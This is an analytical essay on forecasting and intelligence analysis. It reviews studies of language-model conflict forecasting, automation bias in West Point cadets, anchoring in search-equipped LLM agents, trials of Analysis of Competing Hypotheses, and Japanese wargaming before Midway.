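*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether older language models could predict escalations in armed conflict. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted no escalations in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It was therefore right 115 times but missed all five escalations that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. A simple statistical formula predicted all five, using eleven numbers from the preceding period and no information about which country they came from. Its published scores imply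 about 17 false alarms, so it was right only about 103 times.

A government that mobilised at every alarm would have called up its reserves 22 times for five escalations. Whether that is better than GPT-4o's record depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a surprise, a comparison Elazar also had to make in 1973.

Metaculus also runs its own bots, and its standard instructions remind them that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is good advice for most questions in most weeks, but Israeli intelligence reasoned in roughly the same way in the first days of October 1973, just before Egypt and Syria attacked.

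### Forecasting an opponent who reacts

None of these contests had an opponent who adapted to the forecaster. Some questions were about wars, in which each side reacts to the other, but there is no sign that an army changed its plans because of a bot's prediction. Even in RAID, where Red's players could act freely, they did not know when they were facing the software.

A commander with an adaptive opponent needs conditional forecasts. At the river, Blue wants to know where Red will attack if Blue guards the north and where Red will attack if Blue guards the south. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now using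 Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, came closer to testing for pattern fixation. They gave language models the news reports available at 11 points early in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, and asked 42 questions with checkable outcomes. The models had finished training before the war, so they could not have memorised what happened.

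In June 2025, strikes on Iran stayed limited and Iran retaliated weakly, an obvious pattern to fixate on. After the first strikes of 28 February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash both argued that this precedent no longer held, because Iran's leaders had already survived one such attack and had less to fear from another. Claude called it the "June 2025 Template" problem.

The models' answers were less consistent the day before the strikes. When Li and colleagues asked about an attack, all the answers indicated that one might be imminent. When they next asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, the answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash leaned towards diplomacy, citing reports of progress at talks in Geneva. Claude's answer stayed closer to its first. A staff using one of the less consistent models could have received a warning or a reassurance from the same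 news reports, depending on which question it asked.

The study included no human analysts for comparison. The models also answered each question separately, with no memory of their earlier answers, so they had no previous estimate to stay too close to. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 test, EvolveCast, in which models had to update their forecasts and typically changed them too little.

### Cadets and an unreliable adviser

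People sometimes reject good machine advice, an error called algorithm aversion. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overruling a combat system that had correctly identified it as civilian. The opposite error, automation bias, is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

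Kahn and colleagues looked for both errors in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier rounds and five harder ones. After each answer, they were usually given advice from what was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also told them either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

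The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

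The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. The public did hardly better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Cadets changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst, but testing made a difference. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would be. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result also suggests that officers would rely more on a poor tool if their army told them it was well tested.

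The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets refused correct AI advice in 44.4% of 516 rounds, and the public in 45.1% of theirs. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would have received advice only about 524 times in total. The 516 rounds must therefore include some in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues seem to count a cadet who was right and kept that answer as refusing advice.

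If half the advice was correct and the cadets did as well as they had in practice, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 60 times, but the researchers counted 229 refusals. It is therefore unclear how common aversion was, and whether it was much more common than automation bias, as they concluded.

### How far cadets can stand in for officers

The cadets will all become army officers, and the sample came from a compulsory course, so it was not limited to those interested in technology. But they were about 22 years old, had never commanded troops in war, and took a roughly 12-minute survey for a little course credit. Fewer than half of those invited completed it. Older officers may know less about AI or trust their own judgement more. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and officers later in their careers.

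Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot show this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The researchers argue that this gap matters little because the aircraft task had not changed, but people's attitudes to AI advice may have changed.

The task was also far simpler than assessing an enemy. No participant had spent years learning how the enemy behaves, so the experiment could not show whether a machine's advice would weaken expectations formed that way. It also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. People can also fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. That is probably the greater danger before a surprise attack, and it resembles Dayan and Meir's trust in listening devices that were switched off.

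The experiment also could not show what happens with a good tool, because about half of the tool's advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and the analyst using it catches half of its mistakes. Wrong estimates get through 10% of the time. If a better tool is right 95% of the time and the analyst stops checking, only 5% get through. The army is better off on average, but an enemy who learns what fools the tool will also fool the analyst, who now fixates on the tool's answer instead of a learned pattern.

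### An aid that followed commanders' eyes

Some tools only point out what the user has missed, without offering an estimate. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested one with 25 students, most of them in officer training or other military programmes. Each student commanded a simulated convoy crossing hostile territory, with three drones searching for missiles ahead of it. An eye-tracker followed the student's gaze on the main map display. If the student did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an event, such as the destruction of a drone, the display showed a warning message or a flashing box.

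Every student did one mission with the aid and one without. The score depended mainly on the convoy's final condition, and also on speed and on reporting late air strikes. Students scored significantly higher with the aid (p = 0.013), but the improvement appeared only among those who did the unaided mission first. Those who began with the aid did about equally well both times.

Jei and colleagues suggest that the aid may help most once people know the task, but practice could also explain this pattern. If the aid adds five points and practice from the first mission adds another five, students who get the aid second will improve by ten. Students who get it first will lose five points when the aid is removed and gain five from practice, so their scores will not change. In that case, the aid would have helped both groups, but practice would have hidden the benefit in the group that had it first.

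The aid did not significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption, and 88% of them said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may respond to signals they are not aware of, but did not test this.

None of this shows that the aid helps people revise a belief. The changes it highlighted were plain facts, such as a lost drone or a broken radio link, and they did not contradict any theory the students held about the enemy. In Endsley's terms, the aid supported perception. It would not have warned an analyst who read the report of tracks near the southern ford and decided that the tracks meant nothing.

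An eye-tracker could still help researchers study belief persistence. In the MDC2 battles, nobody could tell how often commanders overlooked a correct report and how often they read and dismissed it. A record of where they looked would help separate the two.

### Language models that search for evidence

An analyst may also ask a language model to search the reports. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on a similar task, but with invented documents and no human users. Each model had to answer a factual question, such as who wrote a certain fictional book, by searching a small collection in which some documents supported the right answer and others supported a wrong one.

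In the first test, the first page of results always showed the same three documents, and the experimenters changed only whether the misleading or the correct document was at the top. In the second test, each model answered the same questions with and without a suggestion from a user, who named the wrong person, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

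| Model | Rise in wrong answers when the misleading document came first | Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | None detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | None detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | None detected |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 34.0 |
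| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21.5 |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too much missing data for a reliable result. GLM-5's low figure in the first test is less impressive than it looks, because the model declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials.

All nine models in the table anchored, which means the evidence they saw first had too much influence on their answers. When Xiao and Yu instead gave the models the full text of all the relevant documents at once, the order had no detectable effect on any model except Qwen3-Next. The two tasks differed in other ways, but an analyst with a short file would probably get better results by giving the model the whole file than by letting it search.

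The models that followed the user's wrong suggestion did so in different ways. The two GPT-5.6 models found less of the contrary evidence, apparently in part because they included the suggested name in their searches. Qwen3-Next found documents containing the evidence but often did not open them. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened a document that contradicted the user but still gave wrong answers more often. People fail in similar ways when they don't look for reports that contradict their view, don't read them, or read them without changing their minds.

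The effect of a corrective instruction also varied between models. Xiao and Yu told the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Accuracy rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 for GLM-5, but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax, even though MiniMax opened contrary documents more often. An instruction that an army had tested on one model could therefore make another less accurate.

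Xiao and Yu also gave nine of the models a record of ten fruitless searches. Qwen3-Next then changed its approach in only 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Most of the other models showed a smaller effect. Whether the model was told that the work was its own or someone else's made no detectable difference, so switching to a new model will not help much if it is given the old one's record.

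These models only had to find a name, and there was no penalty for a false answer. The experiment cannot show whether an analyst would notice the models' mistakes, or whether using the models would help him think of explanations he had missed. Companies also replace their models every few months, so the figures apply only to the versions in the table.

### Recording a judgement first

If an analyst writes down his own estimate before he sees the machine's, the two estimates stay independent, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines a procedure based on this idea. A person and an AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The data include 1,055 forecasts by 111 people on 52 geopolitical questions.

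Suppose an analyst choosing between two crossings is right 70% of the time, a machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 62% of cases, and when they agree they will be right 90% of the time. If a second, equally accurate analyst independently decides the cases where they disagree, the final answer will be right 83% of the time. That is only slightly better than the machine alone, but the staff also learns which cases are doubtful. If the first analyst instead sees the machine's answer first and copies it, the two will always agree, they will be right 80% of the time, and the staff will learn nothing from their agreement.

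Writing an estimate down may also make it harder to abandon. Tolcott's analysts had stated theirs several times before they scored the evidence against it. The West Point experiment cannot show whether this happens, because every participant answered before receiving advice. To find out, researchers would have to show half the participants the machine's answer first.

The results for language models also suggest that the analyst should record his estimate without telling the machine what it is. He should ask where the attack will come, because if he asks GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether it will come in the north, the answer may repeat his own opinion and add evidence for it.

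### One answer or several

None of these experiments compared a tool that gives one answer with a tool that shows several. The models' inconsistency before the strikes on Iran is a reason to prefer a tool that shows several. Having to divide 100% among an attack, new sanctions and continued talks would have prevented GPT-5.4 from leaning towards war in one reply and diplomacy in the next.

The alternatives could come from different models. In the spring contest, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though the difference may be due to chance. Adding many weaker bots made the forecasts worse. Models that draw on the same reports may also make the same mistake, like officers reading the same screen.

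A list of alternatives will not help much if the analyst reads only the first line. The tool could therefore show the evidence that would favour each one. In the river example, it might give a 70% chance of a northern attack and a 30% chance of a southern one, and note that bridging equipment near the ford would point to the south. Blue's commander would then know to send his last drone to the ford.

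## Tests of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

In the 1970s Richards Heuer, an analyst at the CIA, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a way to compare several explanations that doesn't require a computer. Analysts score how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer published the method in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*.

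Heuer wanted to correct confirmation bias. He believed that analysts settle on a favourite explanation and then collect support for it, which is easy because most reports fit several explanations. He therefore told analysts to look for evidence that a hypothesis could not explain.

Structured techniques such as ACH spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. In 2004 Congress required American intelligence agencies to use them, and Britain made similar reforms. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, point out that a 2009 US government handbook described ACH as "highly effective" for large amounts of data but cited no evidence.

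### The eight steps

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe Heuer's procedure:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, up to about seven.
2. List the evidence, including things one would expect to see but has not seen.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, marking how well that item fits each hypothesis.
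4. Remove items that fit every hypothesis, and reconsider the hypotheses.
5. Work down each column and draw a tentative conclusion, trying to reject hypotheses instead of confirming them.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or have another explanation.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion was wrong.

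In a common version, the analyst marks each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative marks. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks first.

### A small matrix

Suppose Blue has three reports about the river and had no earlier reason to think Red more likely to attack at one crossing than the other. Trucks are heading for the northern bridge, and Red's radio traffic is heavier in the north. Each of these two reports is 0.8 times as likely if Red will attack in the south as if Red will attack in the north. The third report is drone footage of bridging equipment near the southern ford, which is ten times as likely if Red will attack in the south.

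| Report | Hypothesis A: attack in the south | Hypothesis B: attack in the north | Likelihood ratio, A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks in the north | Inconsistent | Consistent | 0.8 |
| Radio traffic in the north | Inconsistent | Consistent | 0.8 |
| Bridging equipment in the south | Consistent | Inconsistent | 10 |
| Result | 2 inconsistencies | 1 inconsistency | 6.4 |

An analyst who counts inconsistencies will expect the attack in the north. But if the starting odds are equal and the reports are independent, Bayes' rule gives odds of 0.8 × 0.8 × 10, or 6.4 to 1, in favour of the south, a probability of 86%.

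The count goes wrong because two weak reports outweigh one strong one. Marking the bridging equipment −2 and the others −1 produces a tie. If one more weak report arrives from the north, the count favours the north again, although the odds still favour the south by about 5 to 1.

A careful analyst might avoid this mistake at step 4 by striking out the trucks and the radio traffic because they barely distinguish the two hypotheses. But analysts get almost no guidance on how weak an item must be before they remove it. They also get little on the difference between −1 and −2. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and three count more heavily against B. The first marks all three heavier items −2, so B totals −6 against A's −5, and A wins. The second marks two of them −2 and one −1, which gives a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases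 and marks them all −1, so B wins by −3 to −5. (The paper accidentally swaps the first and third results.)

The count also leaves out supporting evidence. A hypothesis with marks of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 ranks below one with marks of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, even though four of the five items strongly support the first and almost nothing supports the second. Mandel and colleagues suspect that Heuer misapplied the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but one film of bridging equipment does not rule out a northern attack, since Red may have brought the equipment south for another reason.

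The matrix also leaves out starting probabilities. If Blue had good reason to favour a northern attack by 20 to 1 before the reports came in, the odds afterwards would still favour the north by about 3 to 1. But the analyst would fill in the same matrix and get the same count if the starting odds were even.

### Early trials

In January 2000 Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an early experiment comparing a structured method with less formal analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found significant advantages for the structured method. However, Cheikes and colleagues describe his results as mixed, because the method helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

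Cheikes and colleagues tested ACH in their 2004 experiment on the explosion aboard the battleship *Iowa* and published it as a journal article in 2008. Twelve of their 24 participants studied a short ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read the 60 items of evidence. The other twelve read the evidence and filled in the matrix only at the end.

The researchers measured bias by the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation and how strongly they thought the next batch of evidence supported it. Among people who had never worked as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ACH did not make either group significantly more willing to abandon its first choice.

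The apparently large difference among novices comes from comparing seven people with five. Each person supplied nine pairs of figures, and the statistical test treated all 108 pairs as if they had come from different people. The control group also scored the evidence later than the ACH group, when their opinions might have hardened. The researchers found no sign of this timing effect among the experienced analysts, but among the novices they could not separate it from the effect of ACH.

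*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) also reviews work with 27 junior engineers. Some used ACH and others used one of two other techniques, but the ACH users did not consistently do better. A 2017 review by Coulthart nevertheless concluded that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion.

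### Fifty British analysts

The most direct test of ACH on working analysts took place at a British intelligence organisation. On average, the 50 participants were about 28 years old and had worked as analysts for 14 months. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem. The others tackled the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave, and Dhami and colleagues analysed their written working.

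The analysts had to judge which tribe a man came from after he was captured in an invented region with four tribes: the Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). They received twelve facts about him, such as his age group and languages, and the percentage of each tribe that had each characteristic. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

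| Result | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only the evidence against each tribe | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

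(Some rows leave out analysts whose working did not contain the necessary information.)

The difference in average error could be due to chance, because the figures are compatible with ACH doing anything from reducing the error by two points to increasing it by eleven. The trial therefore makes a large improvement very unlikely, but it does not prove that ACH does harm.

Ignoring the size of the tribes was a serious mistake. An analyst who weighed all twelve characteristics perfectly but assumed that the tribes were equally large would have put the Acanda first at 36%, just ahead of the Conda at 33%. But the Acanda are the least likely answer because there are so few of them. More than half of the control group considered the tribes' sizes, yet only a third chose the right tribe, so some of them must have made other mistakes.

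The ACH group did better at some parts of the work. They were more likely to list all the relevant evidence and to check whether their conclusion depended on a few assumptions. They were also much better at judging which facts were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the control group. But ACH users who judged usefulness better were not noticeably more accurate in their conclusions. They seem to have learned which facts mattered without learning how to combine them.

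Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting inconsistencies, so the trial provides little evidence about how well the rule works. It does test what happens when an organisation trains analysts in ACH, which an agency paying for the course needs to know. Most of the group also counted supporting evidence, as the control group did, which Dhami and colleagues consider an improvement on Heuer's rule. In an earlier study they cite, US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

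### Uncertain evidence

In 2019 Martha Whitesmith published a test of ACH that used an intelligence scenario. Karvetski and Mandel's *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) reports that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order of evidence.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin in which people playing analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave contradicted one another more and were no more accurate than a control group's. They also tended to count two facts that always occurred together as two separate pieces of evidence, and pointing out the overlap made them do this more.

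For their main experiment, Karvetski and Mandel recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to play police analysts. In six cases, participants decided whether a graffiti suspect belonged to a gang or was a street artist with no gang connection. Each case had a background check, described in words such as "likely", and claims from two informants graded on NATO's scale for source reliability. Some participants worked through an online version of ACH, and the control group used no set method.

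The task had no right answers, so the researchers tested whether people's conclusions were consistent with their own reading of the evidence. They first asked what probability each person attached to "likely" and to each NATO grade, then used Bayes' rule to work out what that person should conclude. ACH users came no closer to this standard than the control group. Both groups were far too cautious. By their own figures, they should have moved an average of 33 percentage points away from 50%, but they moved only 13.

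The six cases were three pairs of mirror images, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent person would have swapped the probabilities too. ACH users missed this standard by an average of 22 points and the control group by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance. ACH users also gave too much weight to worthless evidence. An informant who was no more accurate than chance affected their scores about a third as much as a perfectly reliable one.

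### Trials in legal cases

Researchers have also tested ACH on lawyers and forensic experts, who have to judge conflicting evidence too. In 2021 Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either instruction in ACH or general information about biases (*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*). The students then read about a criminal suspect and chose questions to investigate. Both groups preferred questions that might clear him, so there was little bias for ACH to correct. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

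In 2025 Jana Otzipka tested ACH on 222 law students who were assessing an ambiguous killing. She again found no confirmation bias to correct, but the students who used ACH became more confident in their judgements of guilt, according to Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, an entry in an online catalogue of reasoning methods. Such added confidence would be worrying in an intelligence agency, where a confident estimate discourages people from looking further.

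Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as expert witnesses hired by the defence, the victim's lawyers or the court, and to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the allegation than those working for the victim's side did. ACH did not significantly change this bias or how credible participants found the allegation.

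The control group in that trial followed the usual German procedure, which already requires experts to consider other hypotheses and try to refute them. The trial therefore tested whether ACH adds anything to that requirement. The researchers had planned for at least 206 participants but could not find enough qualified people, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

### How many analysts have the bias?

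Dhami, Belton and three other researchers published further studies of ACH in 2024. In the first, 161 staff and students at a British university chose between two hypotheses using evidence laid out in ACH's format, in plain text, or in a matrix with the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top. Most people who saw the ACH format or the text chose the hypothesis with the most support, apparently ignoring the evidence against it, but most who saw the hypotheses down the side did not. An agency that wants to keep the matrix could, at no cost, try swapping its rows and columns.

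The second study involved 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets without ACH training. From their choices, the researchers inferred that 41 had weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 12 had relied only on supporting evidence, and 9 had relied only on contrary evidence. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence changed theirs, although ACH tells analysts to count that kind of evidence.

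The task is too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that analysts are less biased than supporters of ACH assume. The hypotheses were invented, the researchers had already labelled each item consistent or inconsistent, and no participant had a prior preference among the hypotheses. In the 1989 Army experiment, by contrast, analysts had to commit to an estimate and interpret the reports themselves, and they discounted the contrary ones. The Dutch results suggest that most analysts can weigh both sides fairly when they have no prior opinion, unlike Zeira and Amidror, who had strong ones.

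### What defenders of ACH say

Defenders of ACH can object that the laboratory tasks were short and tidy, whereas real analysts work for weeks on problems with vague hypotheses and missing evidence. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should work better on tidy problems, so if it fails on those, they see no reason why it should help with messy ones.

That reply is not fully convincing. The matrix is partly an aid to memory, and people need little help remembering twelve facts printed on a page. The *Iowa* exercise was a fairer test because it had 60 items, and ACH did not help experienced analysts there. But the exercise took only about two hours. An analyst who returns to a problem after a month might benefit more from a written matrix, although none of these trials tested that.

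Another defence of ACH is that it leaves a record others can check. Houck, in *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels*, recommends it to forensic scientists as a way to make their reasoning explicit and open to challenge. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, makes a similar case for structured techniques in the armed forces.

The British trial gives this defence some support. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, which a supervisor could have seen, as the researchers did, because the analysts had written everything down. But the record was often a poor guide to the analyst's reasoning, since only one of the 25 applied the scoring rule consistently. Many analysts also keep such records without training. In the control group, 16 of the 25 people drew a matrix unprompted. Researchers still need to test whether supervisors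 who see a matrix catch more mistakes than those who read an ordinary report.

Step 8, listing signs to watch for, could be useful even if the scoring is not. Israeli officers had a copy of Hamas's attack plan but did not continuously check Hamas's preparations against it. A list of warning signs might have prompted them to keep checking. In the British trial, 18 of the 25 ACH users named at least one sign to watch for. They listed 22 signs that could confirm their conclusion, 19 that could contradict it and 27 that could do either. The trial did not test whether they would have acted on these signs.

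The claim that ACH helps novices rests mainly on results from the twelve inexperienced people in the *Iowa* experiment. Later trials count against it, because ACH did not improve the judgements of the British analysts, who were fairly new to the job, or of the Canadian graduates and law students, most of whom presumably had no experience of intelligence work.

Heuer also recommended ACH for groups, because a matrix shows colleagues where they disagree. Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, tested software that let people share their matrices. Dhami and colleagues report that the participants were students in nine groups of three. Groups whose members started with different opinions showed less confirmation bias than groups whose members agreed, but no less than people working alone. Every group used ACH, so the difference between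 the groups came from the mix of opinions. Pirolli suspected that the effort of collaborating through the software had cancelled out any benefit.

This fits the finding that sincere dissent makes groups less biased. An agency would probably gain more by having people who disagree work together than by giving like-minded people an ACH matrix.

### Correcting and averaging probabilities

*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, criticises Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson for blaming analysts' failures on emotion and psychological bias while ignoring errors of logic. The British trial supports this criticism. The captive could belong to only one tribe, so the probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the ACH group's averaged 177%.

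Mandel and colleagues corrected this error after the analysts had finished. Their method finds the closest set of probabilities that adds up to 100%. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the method subtracts five percentage points from each, giving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The researchers then averaged the corrected figures across analysts.

| Probabilities used | Average error | Reduction |
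|---|---|---|
| As the analysts gave them | 23 points | None |
| Corrected to add up to 100% | 15 points | 35% |
| Corrected, then averaged across all 50 analysts | 9 points | 61% |

Dividing each probability by the total, which requires only a calculator, worked slightly better than the first correction and left an error of 13 points. Combining just three analysts' estimates gave most of the benefit of averaging. An average that gave more weight to analysts whose original figures were more consistent did no better than a simple one.

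These gains are less impressive than they look. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 13 points, which is lower than the typical analyst's error even after the first correction. Correcting and averaging both pull extreme answers towards the middle, and the right answers in this problem were not very extreme. When the researchers applied the same treatment to random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount.

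But the average of all 50 analysts' estimates also beat the 25% guess, and larger groups got steadily better at ranking the tribes from most to least likely. Averaging random numbers produced no such improvement, so the analysts evidently had some useful knowledge that their individual mistakes had hidden.

Mandel and colleagues cite two other results from real intelligence work. A 2014 study by Mandel and Barnes found that analysts' forecasts were too cautious, and that moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of this error. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner found that analysts' forecasts were substantially more accurate in a classified prediction market than when analysts answered the same questions in the usual way. The market combined everyone's forecasts and showed them the result.

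None of these corrections would have improved the Israeli estimate of October 1973 much. An analyst who gives war a 5% chance and peace 95% already has a total of 100%, so there is nothing to adjust. Even in the British trial, analysts' totals were close to 100% when they had only two options, friendly or hostile. Averaging the estimates of ten analysts who all believed the Concept would still have given an estimate based on the Concept. Moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% would have made a low estimate of war even lower.

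A remedy for confirmation bias has to change how people read the evidence. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, in which people were told to imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less inclined to discount evidence against their view. The instruction is similar to asking whether one would have doubted a welcome report for the same reason.

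### Evidence planted by an enemy

The main trials of ACH hardly tested it against deception. The analysts in the British trial learned that the captive had taken a truth serum, so they could rely on everything he said. Nearly all the evidence about the *Iowa* was reliable. The informants in the graffiti cases varied in reliability, but none was trying to mislead a particular analyst.

An enemy who knew that Blue counted inconsistencies could fool it with little effort. In the small matrix, the bridging equipment favours the south by ten to one, and each weak sign from the north reduces those odds by a fifth. Red would need eleven such signs to make the north look more likely if Blue used Bayes' rule with these ratios, but only two if Blue counted inconsistencies. Red could produce those two by sending some trucks to the bridge and having a few radio operators talk there all night.

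Blue could protect itself by adding the hypothesis that Red will attack in the south and is faking activity in the north. All three reports are consistent with this, so it ranks above both original hypotheses. But they are also all consistent with the hypothesis that Red will attack in the north and has put the bridging equipment in the south as a decoy.

The matrix then ends in a tie between two deceptions that point to opposite crossings. To choose between them, Blue has to judge which one Red is more likely to attempt, and the count does not measure that. Red can spare trucks and radio operators more easily than bridging equipment, which is a reason to guard the ford.

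## Wargames with a free opponent

Blue could test its estimate by asking a capable officer to play Red and try to win, instead of scoring reports in a matrix. If Blue's staff moves its reserves to the northern bridge and the officer crosses at the southern ford, the staff sees its mistake without losing any soldiers. A loss in the game is also harder to set aside than the papers officers received from the Israeli devil's advocate in September 2023, because the losing commander has to explain it.

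Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, follows Peter Perla in defining a wargame as a model of war without real forces, in which players on opposing sides make decisions that affect what happens next. Rubel, who then ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues that a game can only indicate what might happen and why, not predict a war. If Red crosses at the ford, Blue can no longer say that a crossing there is impossible. But Blue learns much less about how likely the real enemy is to try one, because the officer playing Red may be cleverer than the enemy, or more willing to take casualties because they are simulated.

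Players can also learn false lessons from games. Rubel calls the faults that corrupt cause and effect in a simulation "game artifacts". For example, an umpire might look up the result of a battle in the wrong table, and every later decision would rest on that mistake. A commander who dislikes a game's result can therefore always blame the game, sometimes correctly.

### The Japanese games before Midway

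In the spring of 1942 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to invade Midway, an American island base in the Pacific, and destroy the American fleet when it came to help. He thought the Americans were demoralised and that he would have to lure them out. *H-006-1*, a US Navy history of the battle (Cox, 2017), quotes the line "the enemy lacks the will to fight" from the Japanese operations order. Yamamoto kept his battleships several hundred miles behind his aircraft carriers because the Americans might stay away if they saw his full strength.

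Yamamoto's commanders rehearsed the Midway plan aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, ran the games and was the chief umpire. In one game, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire threw dice and ruled that they had scored nine hits, sinking the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* stayed sunk, but reappeared in a later game about the next campaign. In the real battle a month later, Japan lost both ships and two other carriers.

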